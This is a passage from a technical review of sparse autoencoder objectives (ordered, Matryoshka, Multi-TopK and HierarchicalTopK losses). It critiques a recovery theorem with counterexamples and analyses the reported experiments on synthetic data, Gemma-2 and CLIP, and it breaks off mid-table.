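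### Does the recovery theorem hold?

Wang and colleagues state a theorem for data with a known true dictionary of n directions, numbered from most to least frequent. It assumes that every input is an exact sum of at most k of these directions, with positive activations, and that any 2k directions are linearly independent (the spark condition). According to the theorem, every global minimum of the ordered loss then has exactly the true directions, in that order, with the true activations.

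The following checks are our own, and they suggest that the theorem is false as stated.

#### Frequency and strength

Like the Matryoshka loss, the ordered loss favours putting latents that fire often or strongly first, so the order depends on both frequency and strength. Suppose k = 1 and two perpendicular directions, f₁ and f₂, never occur together. f₁ occurs on 60% of inputs with strength 1, and f₂ occurs on the other 40% with strength 2. If f₁ comes first, the one-latent prefix can't reconstruct f₂, and its average squared error is 0.4 × 2² = 1.6. If f₂ comes first, the error is 0.6 × 1² = 0.6. The loss is therefore lower with f₂ first, although f₁ is more frequent.

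The proof assumes the frequency order without deriving it from the loss. In the synthetic data Wang and colleagues used to illustrate the theorem, every direction has the same distribution of strengths, so the loss favours the frequency order anyway.

#### Unique activations, but not a unique dictionary

The spark condition makes the activations unique if the dictionary is known. If two different sets of k activations gave the same input, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions, with nonzero weights, that sums to zero, which the condition rules out.

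It doesn't make the dictionary itself unique. Dictionaries A and B in the parent-and-child example both satisfy the condition, and with k = 2 both reconstruct every input exactly. We can't tell them apart from the data, because the child never occurs without its parent.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, showed that k + 1 random samples for every possible combination of k directions would be enough. With 100 directions and k = 5, there are about 75 million combinations, which would require about 452 million samples. Wang and colleagues' synthetic data had 100,000 samples. Fewer samples than the condition requires may be enough in practice, but many combinations never occur in text.

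#### Short prefixes can increase the full error

The proof also relies on a lemma that any minimum of the ordered loss minimises the error of the full dictionary. This is true for PCA, where the prefixes never conflict, but the prefixes of a sparse dictionary can conflict.

Let d₁ and d₂ be unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8. The input is d₁ in 60% of cases and d₂ in the rest. The autoencoder has two latents and k = 1. Both prefixes have equal weight, so we can add their errors.

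| Dictionary | One-latent error | Full error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 is d₁, latent 2 is d₂ | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Latent 1 is d₁ and fires on every input | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.288 |
| Latent 1 lies between d₁ and d₂ and fires on every input | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.191 |

The true dictionary has no full error, meaning no error when both latents are available, but its short prefix reconstructs nothing on d₂. A single latent that serves both inputs lowers the total loss by more than half. The only other dictionary with no full error puts d₂ first and has a total loss of 0.6. The dictionary that minimizes the ordered loss therefore has a full error above zero, which contradicts the lemma.

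With these frequencies and equal weights, this happens whenever the similarity exceeds 0.58. If the short prefix has a weight of 0.9, a similarity just above 0.2 is enough.

The proof goes wrong at the last latent. The argument is that if the full dictionary leaves some reconstruction error, turning the last latent's direction can reduce it without affecting any shorter prefix. This requires the reconstruction error to line up with the last latent's activations across the data. That is inferred from the fact that neither is zero everywhere, but the error may occur only on inputs where the last latent is inactive. The proof has a separate case for a latent that never fires, which relies on the claim that deleting it would lower the loss. In the example, latent 2 never fires, and deleting it changes nothing.

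The lemma can fail even for perpendicular directions if activations can't be negative, as in an autoencoder with ReLU. In the parent-and-child example with k = 2, suppose "Lily" is 20% of the inputs. Dictionary A has a total loss of 0.2. Changing the parent direction from p to p + 0.11c, rescaled to length 1, lowers the one-latent error on "Lily" and slightly raises both errors on the other names. This change, called feature hedging, reduces the total loss to 0.178, but the full dictionary now has an error of about 0.01.

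These examples show only that the theorem can't guarantee that the ordered loss works, so we need experiments to find out whether it does.

### Tests on synthetic data

Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 inputs in 80 dimensions from a dictionary of 100 random directions, with five active in each input. The probability of drawing direction j was proportional to j^(−1.2), so the first direction was about 250 times as likely as the last on any single draw. They trained each type of autoencoder with ten random seeds and chose the settings with the lowest reconstruction error on held-out data.

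| | Stability between runs | Similarity to the true dictionary | Orderedness against the truth | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.016 | 0.0257 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.119 | 0.0339 |
| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 0.531 | 0.480 | 0.054 | 0.0309 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.734 | 0.0073 |

The ordered autoencoder did best on every measure. The reported standard deviation of the fixed-prefix orderedness is 0.673, several times those of the other methods, and could be a misprint for 0.0673. If it is correct, the average of 0.119 is a poor guide to any single run.

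For the other three types, separate runs agreed more closely with each other than with the true dictionary, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the latents are correct.

The ordered autoencoder's low reconstruction error is suspicious because the extra losses restrict the dictionary, so a well-trained top-K autoencoder should reconstruct at least as well. The top-K error was more than three times as high, which suggests that those runs got stuck in poor solutions. The ordered autoencoder's training may have avoided this, but the comparison doesn't show whether the loss or the training schedule was responsible.

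Surprised by the result, Wang and colleagues ran a second test with 32 directions in 16 dimensions and three directions active per input. When all directions were about equally frequent, the ordered, top-K and Matryoshka autoencoders all reached a similarity of about 0.9 to the true dictionary. The ordered autoencoder had an orderedness of about 0.5 and a higher reconstruction error than top-K. The gain in order was therefore smaller than in the first test, and the large gain in recovering the directions disappeared. The prefix weights in this test were also based on the directions' frequencies, which researchers don't know for a language model.

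Reconstruction error was a poor guide to the quality of these dictionaries, because rare directions contribute little to it. Wang and colleagues also measured the relative error of each direction's contribution and averaged these errors over directions, so rare directions counted as much as common ones. This score tracked similarity to the true dictionary much better.

### Tests on language models

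Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents and k = 80 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using nine random seeds for each method. They didn't freeze any latents and used the same prefix weighting for the ordered and Matryoshka autoencoders. Because the ordered autoencoder reconstructed slightly worse, they compared checkpoints with similar errors.

Orderedness between runs reached almost 0.8 for the ordered autoencoder. For the fixed-prefix Matryoshka autoencoder, it was close to zero within the first 128 latents, which formed a single group, and around 0.5 over longer stretches of the dictionary.

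However, the ordered autoencoder had lower average stability over the whole dictionary than both Matryoshka versions. Its early latents were more stable than theirs, but its later ones were less stable. Its advantage over random prefixes disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents.

Results on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, were similar. The ordered autoencoder had the most consistent order, but it was more stable than the random-prefix version only up to about the first 128 latents. The fixed-prefix version was more stable than the ordered one. The pattern held for two text collections, the Pile and Dolma. Agreement fell by about 0.1 to 0.2 when the two runs used different collections.

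The later latents may have trained too little. When two ordered autoencoders started from the same random values and trained on different datasets, their orderedness was close to 1 and their stability about 0.8. Wang and colleagues suspect the scores were high because the later latents barely moved from their starting values, and comparisons with the untrained autoencoders support this. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the two autoencoders learned the same concepts.

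The same problem complicates a test of whether small dictionaries miss concepts. Wang and colleagues inserted latents from a 65,536-latent autoencoder into a 4,096-latent one of the same type, and counted a latent as new information if it improved the reconstruction. 73.8% of latents did so with BatchTopK, 52.7% with random-prefix Matryoshka and 33.8% with the ordered autoencoder. They conclude that the small ordered dictionary was more complete. But poorly trained latents from the large dictionary would also fail to improve the reconstruction, which could also explain the low figure.

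*Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* found that ordered autoencoders reliably identified latents that could steer the model's output, but these latents had more complex activation patterns that were harder to interpret than those of top-K latents.

Other methods make runs agree more without ordering the latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty on the size of the encoder and decoder weights. On images of handwritten digits, an L2 penalty combined with aligned starting weights and decoder directions of length 1 greatly increased agreement between seeds.

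Wang and colleagues did not measure absorption, so their experiments don't show whether one-latent steps prevent it better than a few large groups. Nabeshima tried 100 prefixes per batch instead of 10, and the latents looked similar at a quick glance. This informal comparison suggests that a small number of prefixes may already provide most of the benefit.

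## Nesting the sparsity budget

Budget nesting reconstructs each input from only its j highest-ranked latents, for several values of j, and averages the squared errors. A latent's rank can change from one input to the next, whereas its position in the Matryoshka and ordered autoencoders is the same for every input.

Nesting the sparsity budget aims to produce a single autoencoder that works with different budgets. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) illustrates why one fixed k is a compromise. It trained top-K autoencoders of three widths with k = 32, 64 and 128, and used paraphrases to measure how reliably the latents for rare features fire. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89 in the widest dictionary, but reduced the reliability of the rare latents by an average of 14.8 percentage points across the three widths. Dictionary width changed reliability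 by only about two points.

### One loss for both kinds of nesting

Both kinds of nesting leave some latents out of the reconstruction. A mask v is a list of n zeros and ones that determines which latents count. The masked reconstruction and the general loss are

x̂(v) = b_pre + v₁z₁w₁ + v₂z₂w₂ + … + vₙzₙwₙ

L = Σ_t a_t ‖x − x̂(v⁽ᵗ⁾)‖²

The sum runs over a chosen set of masks, and a_t is the weight of mask t. An auxiliary loss for dead latents can be added as usual. The two kinds of nesting differ only in how they set the masks:

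- Dictionary nesting sets v_i = 1 if i ≤ m, for several prefix lengths m.
- Budget nesting sets v_i = 1 if latent i is among the j highest-ranked latents on the input x, for several budgets j.

The plain top-K loss has a single mask that contains only ones.

In the "Lily" example, suppose "female name" is latent 1, "subject of the sentence" is latent 2 and "start of a story" is latent 3. Their activations are 4.0, 1.5 and 0.5 on "Lily", and 2.0, 3.0 and 0 on "she". If the directions are perpendicular and the full reconstruction is exact, keeping one latent gives these squared errors:

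| Latent kept | "Lily" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| First in the dictionary | "female name", error 2.5 | "female name", error 9 |
| Highest-ranked on the input | "female name", error 2.5 | "subject of the sentence", error 4 |

Dictionary nesting keeps the same latents for every input, so training pushes them to be useful on as many inputs as possible. Budget nesting keeps the strongest latents for each input, so any latent can rank first on the inputs that suit it, and no group of latents has to be useful across most inputs.

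Papers use the name "Matryoshka SAE" for both nesting the budget and nesting the dictionary. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) use it for budget nesting in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*. Like Bussmann and colleagues, they took the name from *Matryoshka Representation Learning*. *VFUSE* (2026), which applies autoencoders to a model of protein structures, uses it for dictionary nesting. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) avoids the confusion by calling the version trained at several top-k levels ActMSAE and the version trained with a single k ArchMSAE.

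### What the smaller budgets reward

The plain top-K loss with k = 2 could not distinguish between four exact reconstructions of the input (3, 1). Adding the error of the highest-ranked latent alone puts them in order:

| Active directions | Activations | Error with two latents | Error with one latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1)/√10 alone | 3.16 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 2.25 and 1.25 | 0 | 1.56 |
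| (2, −1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5 | 2.24 and 2.24 | 0 | 5 |

The extra term favours solutions in which one latent accounts for most of the reconstruction. This can be desirable, since people usually interpret a latent from the inputs that activate it most strongly. But the best solution for a given input is a single latent that points exactly along it, and such a latent may represent a combination of concepts.

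The parent-and-child example shows the same problem. Dictionary A has separate latents for "female name" (p) and for what distinguishes "Lily" (c). In dictionary B, the "Lily" latent has absorbed the parent. A share q of the inputs are "Lily". With k = 2 and errors added rather than averaged, the losses are:

| Loss | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain top-K | 0 | 0 |
| Dictionary nesting: the parent alone, then both latents | q | 2q |
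| Budget nesting: the highest-ranked latent, then both | q | 0 |

With a budget of one latent, A can reproduce only p or c on "Lily", while B reproduces both. Budget nesting therefore favours the absorbed dictionary, whereas dictionary nesting favours the readable one. At a degree of absorption δ, the budget-nested loss is q(1 − δ)², which falls steadily to zero as δ rises to 1, so gradient descent can reach B. In this idealised case, merging p and c never raises the error at any budget and often lowers it, even with larger budgets and other concepts on the same input.

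This is our calculation, and real data may behave differently. For example, the two-budget loss in *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* recovered the correct dictionary. The experiments with the CLIP autoencoder and HierarchicalTopK described below reported good reconstruction but did not measure absorption, so they don't settle whether it occurs.

### Multi-TopK: two budgets

Gao and colleagues tried nesting the sparsity budget (Multi-TopK) in their 2024 preprint. The published version of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* omits the experiment and mentions Multi-TopK only in the author contributions.

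They wanted a progressive code, in which the reconstruction improves as one adds latents in order of activation. Ordinary top-K training gave a progressive code only up to the training value of k. When they allowed more latents after training, the error improved slightly at first and then became much worse, although this harmed the language model's predictions less. They interpret this as a kind of overfitting to k.

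In the example above, with k = 2, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) reproduce (3, 1) exactly at activations of 2.25 and 1.25. If a third latent with direction (0, 1) scores 1 on this input, it does not affect the top-2 loss. Raising the budget to three adds its contribution to an already exact reconstruction, which increases the squared error from 0 to 1.

Multi-TopK makes the lower-ranked latents count during training. The loss that Gao and colleagues give as an example is

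L = L(k) + L(4k)/8

where L(k) is the squared error with k active latents. For k = 32, the budgets are 32 and 128, with weights of 1 and 1/8. The 32 highest-ranked latents train on both errors, and the next 96 only on the second. In the example, the third latent would now receive a gradient that lowers its activation.

These two terms were enough to produce a progressive code across all the budgets tested, but they made the error at k slightly higher than with ordinary top-K training.

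Multi-TopK also made it easier to replace top-K selection after training with a fixed threshold, which lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. For ordinary top-K autoencoders, the two selection methods gave the same reconstruction error at L0 values below the training budget, but the threshold did worse above it. With Multi-TopK, the two methods gave nearly identical error across L0 values.

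### The CLIP autoencoder: budgets in powers of two

Zaigrajew and colleagues applied budget nesting to CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. Their loss is

L = Σ_i α_i ‖x − x̂_i‖²

where x̂_i uses the k_i highest-ranked latents. The budgets k_i are powers of two, up to the size of the dictionary. In the main experiments, the smallest budget was 64 and the largest was the full dictionary of 6,144 latents.

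The experiments compared two sets of weights. Uniform weighting sets every α_i to 1. Reverse weighting decreases from 7 for the smallest budget to 1 for the largest, so good sparse reconstructions matter more. After training, the top-K selection was removed, and every latent with a positive score contributed.

#### The main results

The autoencoders were trained on images from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and tested on ImageNet. The CLIP vectors had 768 dimensions.

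In this paper, "L0" means the share of latents that are zero, so a higher value means a sparser code. The table below converts that share into our usual L0, the number of active latents. "Same class" is the share of images that a classifier labels the same way from the reconstruction as from the original vector.

| Autoencoder | Share of zeros | Active latents | FVU | Same class | Dead latents in training |
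|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.03 | 0.920 | 490 | 0.185 | 0.936 | 0 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | 0.649 | 2,160 | 0.004 | 0.994 | 0 |
| Top-K, k = 64 | 0.950 | 310 | 0.172 | 0.930 | 335 |
| Top-K, k = 256 | 0.900 | 610 | 0.011 | 0.987 | 296 |
| BatchTopK, k = 64 | 0.877 | 760 | 0.162 | 0.931 | 1,477 |
| BatchTopK, k = 256 | 0.882 | 720 | 0.010 | 0.988 | 919 |
| Budget nesting, reverse weights | 0.829 | 1,050 | 0.007 | 0.987 | 4 |
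| Budget nesting, uniform weights | 0.748 | 1,550 | 0.002 | 0.995 | 22 |

The classification figure for the first row comes from the paper's appendix. The main table gives 0.977, which is the appendix's figure for a different ReLU autoencoder (λ = 0.01).

Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that their method offers the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The uniform version beats the weakly penalised ReLU autoencoder on both measures. The comparison with top-K is less clear, because the nested autoencoders have a lower error than top-K with k = 256 but also use many more latents.

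Both nested autoencoders have more active latents than the input has dimensions, so even a dictionary that just copies each coordinate could reconstruct the input exactly. A low FVU at this L0 is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary is good.

The comparison also disadvantages top-K, because the researchers removed the selection step from the top-K autoencoders too. The one trained with k = 64 ran with about 310 active latents, nearly five times its budget. Gao and colleagues had found that ordinary top-K training doesn't prepare an autoencoder to exceed its budget.

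The mismatch was much worse on captions. A top-K autoencoder trained on images with k = 32 had about 1,700 active latents on captions and an FVU of 1.095, so its reconstructions were worse than predicting the mean input every time. The nested versions, also trained on images, had FVUs of 0.060 with reverse weights and 0.026 with uniform weights. Budget nesting clearly helps when top-K selection is absent at inference, but the test doesn't show how the top-K autoencoder would have done with it.

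#### Smaller budgets and larger dictionaries

Zaigrajew and colleagues also trained nested autoencoders with only two budgets, 128 and 256, and compared them with top-K autoencoders trained at each budget. The nested autoencoders were about as sparse as the k = 128 autoencoder and reconstructed about as well as the k = 256 autoencoder. This is stronger evidence for nesting than the main table because the training budgets match, although the researchers again removed the top-K selection at inference.

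The share of zeros makes the effect of a larger dictionary look better than the number of active latents does. For reverse weighting, the results were:

| Latents | Share of zeros | Active latents | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 0.829 | 1,050 | 0.007 |
| 12,288 | 0.884 | 1,430 | 0.005 |
| 24,576 | 0.927 | 1,790 | 0.003 |

The researchers report that only their method consistently improved in both sparsity and reconstruction as the dictionary grew. But the number of active latents rose by 70%, so a person who wants to read every active latent on an image would have more to read.

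#### Dead latents and named concepts

The nested autoencoders had very few dead latents, even though Zaigrajew and colleagues used no auxiliary loss. The largest budget probably explains this. It covers the whole dictionary, so every latent with a positive score receives a gradient, no matter how low its rank. The 12,288-latent dictionary had more dead latents, 124 with reverse weights and 491 with uniform weights.

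To find out which latents stood for recognisable concepts, the researchers compared each decoder direction with CLIP's vectors for a list of common words. A match needed a cosine similarity above 0.42 and at least twice that of the second-best word. Each latent could have only one concept, the word it matched best. In the 6,144-latent dictionaries, 140 latents passed with reverse weights and 125 with uniform weights, compared with 238 for top-K with k = 64 and 134 with k = 256. Better reconstruction therefore didn't bring more named concepts. We can't tell from these counts which dictionary is more readable, because the word list contains many near-duplicates, such as "blue" and "bleu", and can't be used to identify more complex concepts.

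### HierarchicalTopK: every budget up to K

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, include every budget from 1 to K. Their loss is

L = (1/|J|) Σ_{j in J} ‖x − x̂_j‖²

where x̂_j uses the j highest-ranked latents, J is the list of budgets, normally 1, 2, …, K, and |J| is the number of budgets in it. The word "hierarchical" refers to these nested sets of active latents, not to parent and child concepts.

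A latent of rank r is in every reconstruction with j ≥ r. With K = 128, the latent of rank 1 therefore trains on all 128 errors, the latent of rank 64 on 65, and the latent of rank 128 on one.

#### The running sum

The encoder and the top-K selection run once per token. The loss then takes four steps:

1. Sort the K active latents by activation, largest first.
2. Multiply each latent's decoder direction by its activation.
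3. Add these contributions one at a time to the offset b_pre, which gives K reconstructions.
4. Compute the squared error of each reconstruction and average the K errors.

On "Lily", the activations are 4.0, 1.5 and 0.5 and their directions are perpendicular, so the three errors are 2.5, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.92.

A simple program that stores every intermediate reconstruction needs a lot of memory. With K = 128 and 2,304-dimensional inputs, that is almost 295,000 numbers per token. Balagansky and colleagues wrote a special program for graphics processors that updates the running sum and the loss together, without storing the intermediate vectors. They measured these times per training step for 65,536 latents and K = 128:

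| Loss and program | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K, standard PyTorch | 18.9 ms | 2.9 GiB |
| HierarchicalTopK, standard PyTorch | 43.9 ms | 19.8 GiB |
| Top-K, OpenAI's program | 11.8 ms | 2.9 GiB |
| Top-K, xFormers program | 8.0 ms | 2.9 GiB |
| HierarchicalTopK, special program | 10.6 ms | 2.9 GiB |

Balagansky and colleagues' claim that HierarchicalTopK runs faster than the original top-K loss is true of OpenAI's top-K implementation, but not of the faster xFormers one. The speed difference comes from the code rather than the loss. In an earlier preprint, they optimised the top-K code in the same way, and it took 9.92 ms per step, compared with 10.05 ms for HierarchicalTopK. With equally optimised code, the extra losses therefore add about 1% to the time per step.

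#### One autoencoder against several

The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, 65,536 latents and a billion tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text. Balagansky and colleagues trained one HierarchicalTopK autoencoder with K = 128. For comparison, they trained separate top-K and BatchTopK autoencoders with k = 32, 64 and 128, and JumpReLU autoencoders with several penalties.

They report that the single autoencoder matched or beat the separate ones at every L0 in this range. At L0 = 64, for which the paper gives exact figures, HierarchicalTopK only matched them, explaining 85.70% of the variance compared with 85.77% for top-K and 85.54% for BatchTopK. The main benefit is that one training run replaces three.

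The conference version adds a test on layer 14 of a larger model, Qwen-2.5-7B. HierarchicalTopK again matched or outperformed the separate autoencoders up to L0 = 64, but did worse at L0 = 128. One possible reason is that the full-budget error is only one of 128 equally weighted terms in the loss. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that computing the loss at fewer budgets could improve performance at large L0 values. In their list of limitations, they still describe the evaluation as restricted to Gemma-2 2B and one text collection. Even with the Qwen test, the results cover only two models, and all come from the method's developers.

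#### Changing the budget after training

Researchers can change k in any top-K autoencoder after training. Balagansky and colleagues tested this at L0 values from 16 to 512. An ordinary autoencoder did best near the sparsity it was trained at, while HierarchicalTopK matched or beat the baselines at every L0 up to 128. Even with one active latent, HierarchicalTopK explained 46% of the variance on average, compared with 35% for a top-K autoencoder trained at k = 128.

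HierarchicalTopK has no loss terms above K, so it isn't trained for larger budgets. BatchTopK's reconstructions, by contrast, kept improving between L0 = 128 and 512. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this to BatchTopK's training, in which the number of active latents varies from token to token.

#### Computing the loss less often

Training doesn't need every budget. Balagansky and colleagues also tried computing the loss at j = 1 and then only at every 8th, 16th, 32nd or 64th value:

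| Budgets in the loss, K = 128 | Number of terms | Weight of j = 1 | Weight of j = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, …, 128 | 128 | 1/128 | 1/128 |
| 1, 8, 16, …, 128 | 17 | 1/17 | 1/17 |
| 1, 64, 128 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Using every 8th value gave the same reconstruction quality as using all of them. In theory this cuts the extra computation to about an eighth, but the practical saving is small because the optimised program adds so little time. Using only every 64th value made the reconstructions much worse at an L0 below 128, but better above it.

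Based on the table, the worse results have two possible explanations. With three terms, the objective doesn't include the reconstruction error at any budget between 1 and 64. The one-latent error also gets a third of the total weight, instead of less than a hundredth, which could distort the directions. Changing the list of budgets while adjusting the weights to compensate would separate the two effects.

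#### Almost-dead latents

To find out why ordinary autoencoders do poorly when the budget shrinks, Balagansky and colleagues counted latents that fire on fewer than one token in 100,000, which they call almost dead. At L0 = 128, all the autoencoders trained with K = 128 had similar numbers of almost dead latents. When the researchers lowered the budget to 64 and then to 32, the number rose much faster for top-K and BatchTopK than for HierarchicalTopK.

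If a latent always ranks between 33 and 128 when it fires, it contributes to an autoencoder with k = 128 but never to one with k = 32. HierarchicalTopK training encourages each latent to rank highly on some inputs, because a low-ranked latent can't contribute at the smaller budgets.

This probably explains only a small part of the reconstruction results, because the counts reach a few hundred at most, less than 1% of the 65,536 latents. A latent can also lose most of its activations without becoming almost dead, and the surviving latents may be badly suited to working in small groups.

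#### Automatic interpretability scores

The researchers measured interpretability with an automatic test like the one Bussmann and colleagues ran with GPT-4o mini. They tested HierarchicalTopK at L0 = 32 and 128, and compared it with top-K and BatchTopK autoencoders trained separately at each budget. HierarchicalTopK scored almost the same at both budgets. For the other two methods, the k = 128 autoencoders tended to score lower than the k = 32 ones.

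This suggests that a single autoencoder can combine the accuracy of a large budget with the readability of a small one. However, the comparison treats the methods differently, because HierarchicalTopK uses the same latents at both budgets, while the top-K scores come from two different dictionaries. Raising the HierarchicalTopK budget only adds weaker activations. Scoring the k = 128 top-K autoencoder with its budget cut to 32 would show how much of the stability comes from the nested loss and how much from using the same dictionary twice.

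Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scores are only a substitute for human judgement, and they did not run a user study. As with the Matryoshka autoencoders, these scores could miss absorption.

#### Replacing top-K with a threshold

The researchers also tested replacing the top-K selection with one fixed threshold for all latents, chosen to keep the average L0 at 64. The top-K and BatchTopK autoencoders had been trained at k = 64, and HierarchicalTopK at all budgets up to 128.

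| | Variance explained with top-K | Variance explained with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| HierarchicalTopK | 85.70% | 85.67% |
| BatchTopK | 85.54% | 85.67% |
| Top-K | 85.77% | 85.11% |

HierarchicalTopK lost almost nothing from the change to a threshold, as Multi-TopK had. With a threshold, some tokens use more latents than the average and others fewer, and an autoencoder trained at many budgets can handle both. Ordinary top-K lost the most, though less than one percentage point, and BatchTopK improved slightly.

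### Does every added latent lower the error?

Balagansky and colleagues state that the optimal model under their loss improves the reconstruction with every latent it adds. The loss encourages this by including an error term for each budget, but doesn't guarantee it, because the loss depends only on the average of these errors. For example, errors of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.2 average 0.8, while errors of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 average 0.9, so the first sequence has the lower loss even though its error rises at the second latent.

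An example of our own shows that a dictionary can force this choice. Suppose the other inputs fix three decoder directions of length 1, w₁, w₂ and w₃. The direction w₁ is perpendicular to the other two, which have a cosine similarity of −0.8. The input is 3w₁ + w₂ + w₃, K is 10, and no other latent fires.

| Activations | Error at j = 1 | Error at j = 2 | Error at j = 3 to 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
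| 3, 1 and 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 3, 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.144 | 0.195 |

In the first row, w₂ and w₃ mostly cancel, so adding only one of them makes the reconstruction worse. Adding the other then makes it exact. The second row is the best solution in which the error never rises, but its average error is higher, so the first row has the lower loss.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that the ten most frequently active latents in its GPT-2 autoencoders often included pairs with nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity close to −1). Gao and colleagues suspect that one latent in such a pair cancels unwanted activations of the other.

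An added latent may also overshoot on some inputs, because the encoder can't compute the best activations for all of them. In the Gemma-2 2B experiment, the average variance explained rose from 46% with one latent to 54% with two and 86% with 64, but the error on some tokens could still have increased at some steps.

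## Which latents carry the strongest activations

Budget nesting and dictionary nesting both change how activation is divided among the latents. Budget nesting affects the order of the latents on each input, while dictionary nesting affects how much each latent contributes over the whole dataset, so "strongest" has to mean something different in each case.

### Three meanings of "strongest"

A latent can have the highest activation on a particular input, the highest average squared activation over all inputs, or the highest firing rate. These invented figures show how the three can disagree:

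| Latent | Firing rate | Activation when it fires | Average squared activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lily" | 0.1% | 8 | 0.064 |
| "female name" | 2% | 3 | 0.18 |
| "punctuation" | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |

"Lily" would have rank 1 on most tokens where it fires, "punctuation" fires most often, and "female name" has the largest average squared activation over all tokens. The last column shows this average, which is the firing rate times the average squared activation on the tokens where the latent fires.

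Activations are comparable only if all decoder directions have the same length. Halving a latent's decoder direction w_i and doubling its activation z_i leaves its contribution unchanged, but could move the latent from rank 5 to rank 1. If the lengths differ, budget nesting could therefore rank latents first even if they contribute very little. Balagansky and colleagues and Zaigrajew and colleagues both keep every direction at length 1, so higher-ranked latents in their autoencoders contribute more.

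Comparing activations between papers also requires knowing the scale of the inputs. Zaigrajew and colleagues scale their CLIP vectors to an average length of √768, or about 27.7, so an activation of 15 adds a vector a little over half as long as a typical input.

### What the latent at each rank trains on

Let z₍ᵣ₎ and w₍ᵣ₎ be the activation and direction of the latent with rank r on one input, and let e_j = x − x̂_j be the error vector left by the j highest-ranked latents. The budget-nested loss with every budget from 1 to K is the average of ‖e_j‖². Changing z₍ᵣ₎ affects e_j only if j is at least r, so

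∂L/∂z₍ᵣ₎ = −(2/K) w₍ᵣ₎ · (e_r + e_{r+1} + … + e_K)

The sum has K terms for rank 1 and one term for rank K. This treats the order of the latents as fixed, as gradient descent does.

Each e_j is the final error e_K plus the contributions of all latents ranked below j. Substituting this gives

∂L/∂z₍ᵣ₎ = −(2/K) [ (K − r + 1) w₍ᵣ₎·e_K + Σ_{i>r} (i − r) z₍ᵢ₎ w₍ᵣ₎·w₍ᵢ₎ ]

The first part in the brackets is the ordinary top-K gradient with a weight that depends on rank. The second part comes from nesting and depends on how much the latent's direction overlaps with those of lower-ranked latents. A positive overlap pushes the activation up, because the latent can substitute for the lower-ranked ones in reconstructions that exclude them. A negative overlap pushes it down, and perpendicular directions have no effect.

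A larger gradient doesn't necessarily mean faster learning. Balagansky and colleagues trained with Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients. This cancels much of the difference in step size between a latent that always ranks high and one that always ranks low. But most latents change rank from token to token, and the tokens on which a latent ranks high have more influence on what it learns.

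### The cost of a low rank

If the directions are perpendicular and the full reconstruction is exact, the squared error at budget j is the sum of the squared activations ranked below j. The latent of rank r is missing from r − 1 of the K reconstructions, so the loss is

L = (1/K) Σ_r (r − 1) z₍ᵣ₎²

The penalty on a latent's squared activation is zero at rank 1. With K = 128, the penalty is 1/128 of the squared activation at rank 2, half of it at rank 65 and almost all of it at rank 128.

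When the directions are perpendicular, the squared activations add up to the squared length of the input (after subtracting the offset). Because this total is fixed, a dictionary can lower the loss only by concentrating more of the total in the highest ranks. For example, a single activation of 2 gives a loss of 0, while four activations of 1, which have the same sum of squares, give a loss of 6/K.

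The L1 penalty also favours the single activation but makes it too small, whereas under budget nesting the best activation for each perpendicular latent is still its true value.

Under dictionary nesting, the loss a latent adds depends on its group instead of its rank. Placing the latent one group later adds its average squared activation to the loss. Putting "Female name" (0.18 in the table above) in an early group would therefore reduce the loss more than putting "Lily" there, even though "Lily" has much higher activations when it fires.

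### Two overlapping directions

Real decoder directions are rarely exactly perpendicular, and when they aren't, nesting changes the activations themselves. For example, if e₁ and e₂ are directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.6, plain top-K with k = 2 reconstructs the input x = e₁ + e₂ exactly, with both activations equal to 1.

Budget nesting with K = 2 adds the reconstruction error from the first latent alone to the loss. If that latent's activation is a, this error is (a − 1.6)² + 0.64, which is lowest at a = 1.6. The best activation for the second latent is 1 − 0.6(a − 1), and the error with both latents is then 0.64(a − 1)². The sum of the two errors is lowest at a = 1.37.

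| Activations | Error with one latent | Error with both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.6 and 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 1.37 and 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

The best compromise raises the top activation by 37% and lowers the other by 22%. It also loses the exact reconstruction that was possible with both latents.

With two prefixes and latent 1 in the shorter one, dictionary nesting has the same loss on this input and therefore the same best activations. The two methods differ once the input contains more of e₂ than of e₁:

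| Input | Plain top-K | Budget nesting | Dictionary nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
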